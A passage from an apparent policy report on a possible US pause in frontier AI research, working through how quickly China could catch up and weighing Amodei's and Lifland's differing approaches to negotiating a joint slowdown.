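The budget assumes the rival carries on as before. If China doubled its research when the United States stopped, the twelve-month catch-up time in the steady-speed example would fall to 8.2 months. After the four-month pause and two-month restart, the United States would have 2.2 months left instead of 6.

China could also combine the compute of several companies, a possibility Parrack considers. If it merged three equally large companies, an American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. With a six-month lead and no copying, Gan's formula then gives a catch-up time of 4.8 months instead of 7.6. The merger would take time, but the United States might not learn of it until after pausing.

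The first Chinese response to Amodei's proposals wasn't encouraging. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised his September essay, in which he argued for a slowdown and also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Given both requests, the Chinese government could easily conclude that the slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead, and it would then have little reason to slow down too.

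Racing could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with human-level general abilities, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the United States could secure its advantage. On this view, a large lead may look to China like "a closing window". That fear could be strongest at the time of a late pause, when the capability gap is widest. But a visible pause would stop the gap from growing, which might give China less reason to act.

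Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei would make China's participation a condition of pausing, whereas Lifland hopes an American pause would help bring it about.

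Under Lifland's approach, the catch-up time limits how long the United States can wait for an answer. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer to set up than domestic rules, since the two countries would have to agree on terms such as who may inspect their companies. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far from an agreement to stop training. With the invented budget, the United States would have four months to negotiate before it had to prepare its next training run.
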